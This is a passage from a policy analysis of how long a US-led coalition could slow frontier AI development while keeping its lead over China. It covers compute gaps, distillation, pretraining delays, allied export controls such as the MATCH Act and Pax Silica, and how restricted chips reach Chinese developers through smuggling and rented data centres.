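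Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a rough cross-check, since many of the best are Chinese. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worries governments most, was six to seven months in October. Bauschard's question about which capabilities a country leads in therefore matters in practice, because the coalition may have more time in one dangerous field than in another.

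The American lead may have grown since the summer. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 160 on Epoch's index in June, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Since late 2024, a 14-point rise at the frontier has normally taken a year, by Epoch AI's measure. Kimi K3 scored about 156 in July, so Chinese developers would have had to improve unusually fast in the autumn to keep the gap from growing. The 3% figure from October, which uses a different scale, suggests that they have kept up.

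Release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true gap. Still, people who can see unreleased models don't put the lead much higher. Amodei wrote in November that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, so the 8 months in the example above is the top of its range.

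### What a shortage of chips does to the rival's pace

Chinese developers have stayed around seven months behind American ones since 2023, so they have been moving about as fast, and r in the formula has been close to 1. They have done this with far less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

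A constant shortage of chips should produce a constant lag. Suppose that more chips and better algorithms together multiply what every developer can do by ten each year (again an illustrative number). A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can then do today what the leader could do a year ago, and next year it will still be a year behind. It falls further behind only while its share of the chips is shrinking. So export controls that hold the compute gap steady preserve the coalition's existing lead, but to push r below 1 and keep it there, they have to widen the gap every year.

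Epoch AI interprets the record similarly. It guesses that the overall compute gap has changed little and that this has kept the capability gap fairly stable. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could grow, because American data centres are expanding quickly while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold Chinese companies back.

A shortage of chips hurts AI developers mostly before the final training run. They spend most of their compute on experiments, including tests of whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. One benefit of scarcity is that it pushes researchers to take risks on methods that save compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for its comparable o1 model, though the figure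 for o1 is speculative. But a larger rival can adopt such methods too, especially if the smaller company publishes them, and some methods save more when a developer has more compute. Epoch AI concludes that greater efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Some people in China's AI industry agree that the shortage hurts. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as expecting the gap to persist "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. Xiang thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical models cheap and widely available. That would help China's economy, but it would not bring a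 Chinese developer to the frontier any sooner.

### What the rival learns from the leader

The formula treats r and s as independent, but part of the rival's speed comes from the leader. The best-documented way of catching up is distillation, in which the rival sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

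Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to pass on much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. The amount of compute saved also varies greatly between tests, and distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks their makers had in mind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but does not eliminate it. Developers probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, for a model to reason well across many kinds of task.

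Nobody has a good measure of how much of China's recent progress comes from distillation. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index since sometime between August and October 2025, and scaling01 considered whether this was a sign of distillation on a larger scale. But catching up is easier than leading, and developers can train for a well-known set of tests, so the same trend would appear with little or no distillation.

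Ideas also spread through papers and job moves, and knowing that something works encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. If a leading developer releases a model's weights, its rivals can use the model without having to reproduce it. Theft can give them the same access, even before the developer has released anything.

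Most of these channels would eventually give the follower nothing new if the leader stopped. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, even though the raw lead is only four to eight months, because much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. With s = 0 and a catch-up time of one year, the formula gives an r between one third and two thirds. The estimate is a judgement by forecasters and is untested, because American development has never halted.

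The example changes a lot if the rival's speed depends on the coalition's. Suppose that a rival 8 months behind moves at r = 1 when the coalition runs at full speed and at r = 0.67 when the coalition halts, with r changing linearly in between. If the coalition runs at half speed, r is 0.83 and the lead lasts 24 months instead of 16. The coalition gains 12 extra months, as it would at any other speed below its full pace. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down at home can gain at most about a year unless China slows down too.

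How soon rivals stop learning from the slowed companies' models depends on what those companies do with their chips. One AI Futures Project proposal would make them use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, so that they keep earning money while doing less research. Rivals could keep distilling the models on sale until their own were as good. A coalition could restrict access to its best models, but it would lose revenue. A CNBC report cited by Tao suggested that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could together widen the performance gap through 2027.

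Security could matter more than either. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models from a determined state. If they raced to build a much more capable system, China could steal it almost at once. If they slowed down while improving their security, they might have a larger lead by the time such a system existed. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the lead can't be stolen.

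### When AI does the research

The formula also assumes that each side progresses at a steady pace. That becomes doubtful once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, because chips then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. A company with ten times its rival's compute can run many more copies of a better model, so the capability gap could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

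In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. The jump in Epoch's index between June and November fits his account, although the score alone doesn't show what caused it.

The main question in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis of American technology controls, is whether this makes a compute lead decisive. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development.

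A coalition may not be able to slow down for longer even if Anthropic's side is right about self-improvement. The extra advantage goes to a developer that uses its best models for research, and several proposals for slowing down would restrict that use. A rival that reached the same stage during the slowdown could start to accelerate while the coalition held back. The rival's r would rise, perhaps above 1, and the coalition's lead would run out sooner than the formula predicts. The rival's smaller supply of chips would still limit how many AI researchers it could run, so the coalition would have a reason to keep denying it chips through the later part of a slowdown.

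How useful each month of the lead is therefore depends on when it is used. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. It would slow AI development sharply once AI has fully automated coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to slow down today. Waiting saves the lead for when it is most useful, but a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind or fail to notice when it should start.

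### The slowdowns tried so far

Anthropic's recent delay is a small test of what a developer gives up by slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

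The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if research and development continued. The estimate comes from the group's mathematical model of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach various levels of ability. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

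Delaying pretraining by six weeks can set progress back by only a few days, because researchers can keep running experiments and improving the methods they will use in the training run. Losing two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to working at about 94% of full pace. But this estimate counts only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may do more to preserve the American lead than to shorten it.

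Other measures would have larger effects. Lifland also estimated the effect of making companies wait before using each new model in AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies may use for capabilities research, with independent auditors checking how they use the rest.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
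|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

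The waiting periods gain less time than one might expect because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this explanation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, after running the AI Futures Project's model themselves. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, since both use the same model and would share its mistakes.

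If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could wait 60 to 90 days and still keep its lead without chip denial, since even five months fits within most estimates of that lead. The 15% cap would use up about the whole year that China is supposed to need after an American halt.

The forecasters disagree with Amodei about whether that much time is enough. In an AI Futures Project example with illustrative numbers, careful domestic regulation reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed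 and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Larsen and Dean also think the year gained from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

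## Keeping the chip-producing states together

Every estimate of how long the coalition can slow down assumes that its suppliers keep refusing to sell to China throughout. The suppliers are companies in half a dozen countries. Most of these countries have no frontier AI developer to slow down, so they contribute mainly by giving up sales.

### One seller or several

The damage one defecting supplier does depends on whether anyone else makes the same product and how quickly the defector can make more of it. Suppose three firms each sell China 100 machines a year, and two of them stop. If the third firm cannot raise its output, China's supply falls by two thirds. If it can make another 200 machines a year, the supply does not fall, and the two firms that stopped have lost their customers to the third. The third firm can probably raise its prices too, so the reward for staying out of a boycott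 grows as more suppliers join it.

*MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this a coordination problem because no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market.

EUV lithography avoids the problem because ASML has no competitor. When the first Trump administration began working in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, it needed to persuade only the Dutch government. The Netherlands bears the cost of the lost sales alone, but no rival can take the orders.

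ASML shares the market for DUV machines with Japanese makers, so the Dutch and Japanese governments have to block sales to China together. DUV machines offer a way around the ban on selling EUV machines to China. According to CNAS, allied firms can still sell Chinese buyers older lithography machines that can make AI chips. The United States and Japan face the same problem with etching and deposition tools, because Tokyo Electron competes with American firms.

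Equipment makers face less competition in servicing machines than in selling them. A factory can choose between a Dutch and a Japanese machine when it buys, but afterwards it depends on the maker for parts, software and trained engineers. Experts cited by CNAS think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without the makers' help. Servicing therefore gives a government leverage over machines its companies have already sold, and it has become the most disputed part of the equipment controls.

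Many more firms make components, although a few parts, such as the precision optics that Zeiss makes in Germany, are as hard to replace as the machine they go into. Restricting high-bandwidth memory requires agreement between South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based, and the United States, where Micron is based. If South Korea dropped out, the United States could not make up for it by holding back Micron's output.

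Companies can also undo a control that their own government supports. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries inside South Korea, according to CSIS, which cites a World Bank analysis. This was legal because Japan had no rule that applied to its technology abroad.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came into line

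Japan and the Netherlands joined the American equipment controls in 2023, under a reported three-way deal. Both governments announced their plans in March. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September.

Chinese factories used the interval to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

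The rush to buy early makes it hard to say what the controls cost the two countries. The controls first raised sales, and any later fall would have been partly due to customers having already bought. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China were lower in 2024 than in 2021, which fits the complaint that allied firms picked up business that American firms had to give up. But those figures do not prove it, because they leave out what American companies ship from factories in other countries. The Dutch still have a lot to lose. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that ASML has told investors China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

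The allied rules were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. He said it also would not create blacklists of Chinese buyers or cover the items China needs to build its own chipmaking equipment. Wolf concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling items that their American competitors could not. Japan also did not adopt a presumption of denial, so its officials could still approve sales of the equipment they had just put under licence.

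The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2023, but as of April 2026, ASML and other companies were still servicing equipment in Chinese factories.

### What allied law allows

Allied governments often have less legal power over exports than Washington does. CSIS compared them in early 2025.

| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, but none covering advanced chips for all of China, with Taiwan a partial exception |
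| Named buyers | Entity List | None in the EU, which has to use sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Particular uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the EU a possible exception |
| Help from citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only, under export law |
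| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

Most of these allied systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons. The main one for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War export-control committee. Adding an item to its list requires every member to agree, including Russia, and can take three years. Members also agreed in its founding document not to direct it against any state.

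Governments can act outside that system when they want to. EU law lets a member state cite public security or human rights to control goods that aren't on any common list, and the Dutch government used this power in 2023. Japan relied on a 1949 trade law. South Korea and Taiwan have used other laws to stop their companies and citizens from helping China's chip industry. CSIS therefore concludes that weak legal powers explain only part of the gap with Washington. The rest comes from limited capacity to enforce the rules and limited willingness to adopt them.

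A European government that came to see uncontrollable AI as a threat to public security could probably use the same EU power to refuse equipment to a country that ignored the coalition's limits. But export laws govern only what leaves a country, so each member would need separate legislation to limit what its own companies may train.

### The MATCH Act

The United States can close some of these gaps itself by applying its foreign direct product rule to allied companies. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms export from South Korea. The country could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

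Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. As CNAS describes that version, it would ban selling critical tools, including DUV immersion machines, to advanced chip factories in China and servicing them there. The ban would cover Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, but factories in China under American or allied control could go on buying. Allied countries would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. If they made too little progress, the commerce secretary would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, unless the government used a national security waiver to allow more time for talks.

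The bill is close to passing but isn't law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Faisal reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the chip bill, along with two others, and that the Senate Banking chairman had given the last approval they needed. Negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that ASML and others get American permission. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the allies' 150 days would run out around the end of May 2027.

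The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill for months. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would hurt chip industries across Europe. He said that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

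IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the ASML sales at risk, but this was a forecast from October for a bill that barred servicing altogether.

CNAS supports the bill and thinks it justifies the diplomatic strain. It expects booming demand for AI chips to make up for much of the revenue that toolmakers lose in China. It answers the objection that tighter controls push China to build its own tools by arguing that Chinese engineers already learn a great deal from the foreign firms that sell and service equipment there. CNAS also claims that one more firm action is unlikely to break alliances that have already survived major shocks, but this is less reassuring. A restraint plan needs allies to cooperate for years, and a country that stays in only because leaving would be worse has little reason to enforce the rules carefully.

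### Pax Silica

The United States also offers its allies membership in Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. The seven original signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, by the end of June 2026.

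Taiwan, home of TSMC, has an ambiguous position in the group. It was invited and took part in summit sessions but had not signed the founding text by late June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

The Netherlands was also a partner at first without signing the Pax Silica declaration. Sjoerdsma signed it on 23 June, during a visit to Washington on which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*).

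Joining Pax Silica commits a government to very little. The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out aims, using verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor". These aims include reducing excessive dependencies, responding to unfair trade practices and giving trusted partners access to AI technology. The passage closest to export control is about cooperating to enforce the signatories' "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each country still chooses its own. The European Commission has confirmed that the text is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Euronews.

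Ten members went a little further on 15 November in the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The signatories were the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not sign, but the occasion was a retreat for founders, so their absence does not necessarily mean they refused. The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

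The material rewards are uncertain too. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but their own companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that will export American AI packages, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. One planned project could help a coalition deny chips to outsiders. It would verify and track valuable cargo through Panama, and perhaps later through other countries, and Bean thinks the data could help enforce export controls on AI chips.

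The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some observers in India have seen Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If it became one, it would provide one of the two things a coalition-first plan requires. The second is a limit on the members' own AI, but none of Pax Silica's texts include one, and its leaders are pushing in the opposite direction. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in which they aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said there that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he presented the initiative as part of winning the AI race.

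The June statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI and, like the declaration, uses the language of shared intentions. A member could sign it and still adopt strict safety rules. But turning the group into a coalition for restraint would require reversing Pax Silica's stated purpose. The MATCH Act and the foreign direct product rule would not help, because they concern only what allies sell to China.

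### Washington as leader

Allies have reasons to doubt that the United States will accept its share of the lost sales, and the controls have come to look negotiable. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China while asking Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up business there. CNAS, which favours tighter controls, calls this "a hard ask" and says the United States must show that it will restrict its own chip sales as well. It also says allies are confused by an executive branch that seems open to trade with China and a Congress that wants to cut it back.

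The other two chip bills attached to the defence package would partly address this complaint. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. American companies would then have to give up sales by law, as the MATCH Act is meant to make allied companies do.

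Washington has also shown that it can cut allies off from American AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied equally to a Dutch engineer at ASML and a Chinese engineer at Huawei. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The government had not published the order when lawyers began to analyse it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

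The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The Pax Silica summit took place during those 18 days. Asked about the directive, a State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg, speaking more generally, said the government was carefully managing the release of advanced models so that friends and partners would not come under attack.

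His explanation is reasonable if the models were as dangerous as officials feared. A plan for restraint needs a government that can act that quickly on a dangerous model. But plans such as O'Keefe's reward members with access to advanced AI, and a member will value that access less if Washington can withdraw it overnight under an order the member cannot read. A coalition could address this by agreeing beforehand who may suspend access, on what evidence and for how long. Pax Silica's founding declaration has no such procedure.

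### Hedging and the power of the middle

Several allies are keeping their options open. Dutch chip companies joined a delegation to China in June, the same week that Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to a source cited in Xu's *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* (2026). In September the Netherlands and Singapore agreed to deepen their semiconductor ties (IO+, *Netherlands and Singapore strengthen semiconductor partnership*, 2026). The EU signed the declaration shortly after the Commission adopted a package of technological sovereignty measures. France, one of the loudest sceptics, called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to the Euronews account that Tao cites.

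None of this makes these countries pro-Chinese. In 2025 the Dutch government seized control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese parent company. Sjoerdsma says he shares the American aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but he objects to Washington making the decision. In May he said that every country is responsible for its own laws.

The fight over the MATCH Act tests whether a middle power can turn a chokepoint into influence over the United States, and so far the result is modest. The softer servicing rule would help ASML if Washington granted the permissions, though Faisal does not say whether Dutch lobbying produced the change. But it would leave American officials to decide when a Dutch company may repair its own machines, which is close to what the Dutch government objects to.

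The Netherlands could in theory apply far more pressure. ASML could stop delivering machines to the factories that make American companies' chips, or stop servicing the machines they already have, which would hurt sooner. But Tom's Hardware notes that ASML itself would struggle without American components, software and customers. TSMC and Samsung would also be among the first companies hurt, and a middle-power coalition would want their governments on its side. Sjoerdsma has not threatened to do either, but has promised to ask the Americans not to enforce their law.

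Acting together would improve the allies' odds. Stan reported that Sjoerdsma told parliament he was in close contact with other European governments about a common response. If Germany withheld Zeiss optics and South Korea withheld memory at the same time, the United States would have to retaliate against several allies at once and could not easily replace any of them. Pax Silica does little to prepare them to act together, since it works through separate agreements between Washington and each partner, which Bean calls a hub-and-spoke model.

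The plan for a coalition of middle powers involves making the United States limit its own AI companies. Even a united group would find that much harder than winning an exemption for a toolmaker. The Dutch experience does not rule out success, because the Netherlands has acted mostly alone and over a commercial interest. A government convinced that its citizens' lives were at risk might accept much larger losses.

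Those who want the United States to lead can reply that allies protest and then comply. The Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 and introduced its own the same year. It signed the Pax Silica declaration while the dispute over ASML was still unresolved. Because allied toolmakers use American technology throughout their products, CNAS expects the foreign direct product rule to give Washington "enormous leverage". The Asian suppliers also depend on Washington militarily, which gives them another reason to comply.

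This reply is convincing about whether allies will stay in the group, but less so about how well they'll perform in it. In 2023 the Dutch took about six months to enforce controls after announcing them. Many estimates put the whole American lead at only slightly longer than that. A similar delay in controlling memory or finished chips would give China time to stockpile them and would weaken a slowdown from the start.

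Dependence also ties allies to whatever policy Washington has. An American president who had decided to slow AI development could use that dependence to get reluctant suppliers to join, but under a president who wants faster growth, it gives the same suppliers a reason to keep quiet about limits.

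## How restricted chips reach Chinese developers

Even if every supplier keeps to an agreement not to sell to China, Chinese developers may still get the chips. Some buy smuggled chips, and some rent chips in data centres abroad. Others buy weaker chips under American licences, and Chinese chip designers have used front companies to get processors made at foreign factories. "Leakage" here means restricted chips, or the use of them, reaching outsiders despite export controls. Licensed sales are a deliberate exception to the controls, but they also add to the computing power available to Chinese developers.

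### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler first needs a buyer that the seller will accept. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares four American criminal cases filed since November 2025 and finds the same steps in each. A front company orders the chips, false paperwork names a user that never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. One front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, was named like an estate agency and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a second shipment. Another, Hao Global in Texas, labelled some of its chips "adapter modules".

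In the largest case, prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder and two other men in March 2026, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China but specifies only $510 million worth that did, all in April and May 2025.

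Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds a physical reason to believe the broader allegation. The reported recipient, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run its servers, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

In the newest case, brought in October, prosecutors accuse a Californian reseller of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*).

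American law allows up to 20 years in prison for illegally exporting restricted chips, but selling them inside China is legal, so the last stage of the trade is fairly open. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Some public institutions even record their purchases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, identifies contracts under which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

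Leading developers may use the same market. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Kimi K3's developer Moonshot AI has rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Inspections do not reliably catch missing servers. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other machines to show inspectors.

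### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use the chips over the internet without importing them, which is called remote access. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Export law restricted where a chip could go and who could own it, but put few limits on who could use it.

Chinese developers can also carry their training data abroad instead of sending it over the internet. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models in data centres there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report (Fortune, 2025).

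A rented chip is about as useful for training a model as one the developer owns. But the data centre's owner can end the rental contract, and the government that licenses the owner's future chip purchases can press the owner to do so. A coalition therefore has much more control over rented chips than over chips smuggled into China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China.

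In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) takes this chronology from New York Times reporting. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion.

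In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and located "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

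A seller that audits its own customer has an interest in the result, and a warehouse count shows only where the chips are on that day. Without serial numbers that outsiders can check, the later statement doesn't clear Megaspeed, but it does mean that the original figure of 50,000 can no longer be used as evidence of smuggling.

The case became a scandal in November 2026 because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. Bloomberg then found evidence of a wider network of Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang, with smuggled chips in a Shanghai data centre, according to *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026). Two people who know her told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these may be chips that Megaspeed bought,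 so this figure cannot be added to the number of chips Megaspeed bought.

Even if Megaspeed smuggled nothing, it let Chinese companies use tens of thousands of chips that they could not have bought. If its true parent was Chinese, as McGuire suspects, its purchases needed licences that nobody applied for.

### Sales under licence

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 controls, and Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a licence for it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100, so the buyers paid around $80,000 for each H100-equivalent. The chips missing from Megaspeed, most of them from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, cost about $15,000 per H100-equivalent at the makers' prices that Epoch AI uses. Smugglers could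 double that price and still charge less than the H20 costs for the same raw speed. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because the chip has plenty of memory and runs finished models better than its speed suggests.

Licensed and smuggled chips compete for the same customers. In the three months after the H20 restriction, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation. When Washington dropped the restriction in July 2025, grey-market demand seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market had recovered.

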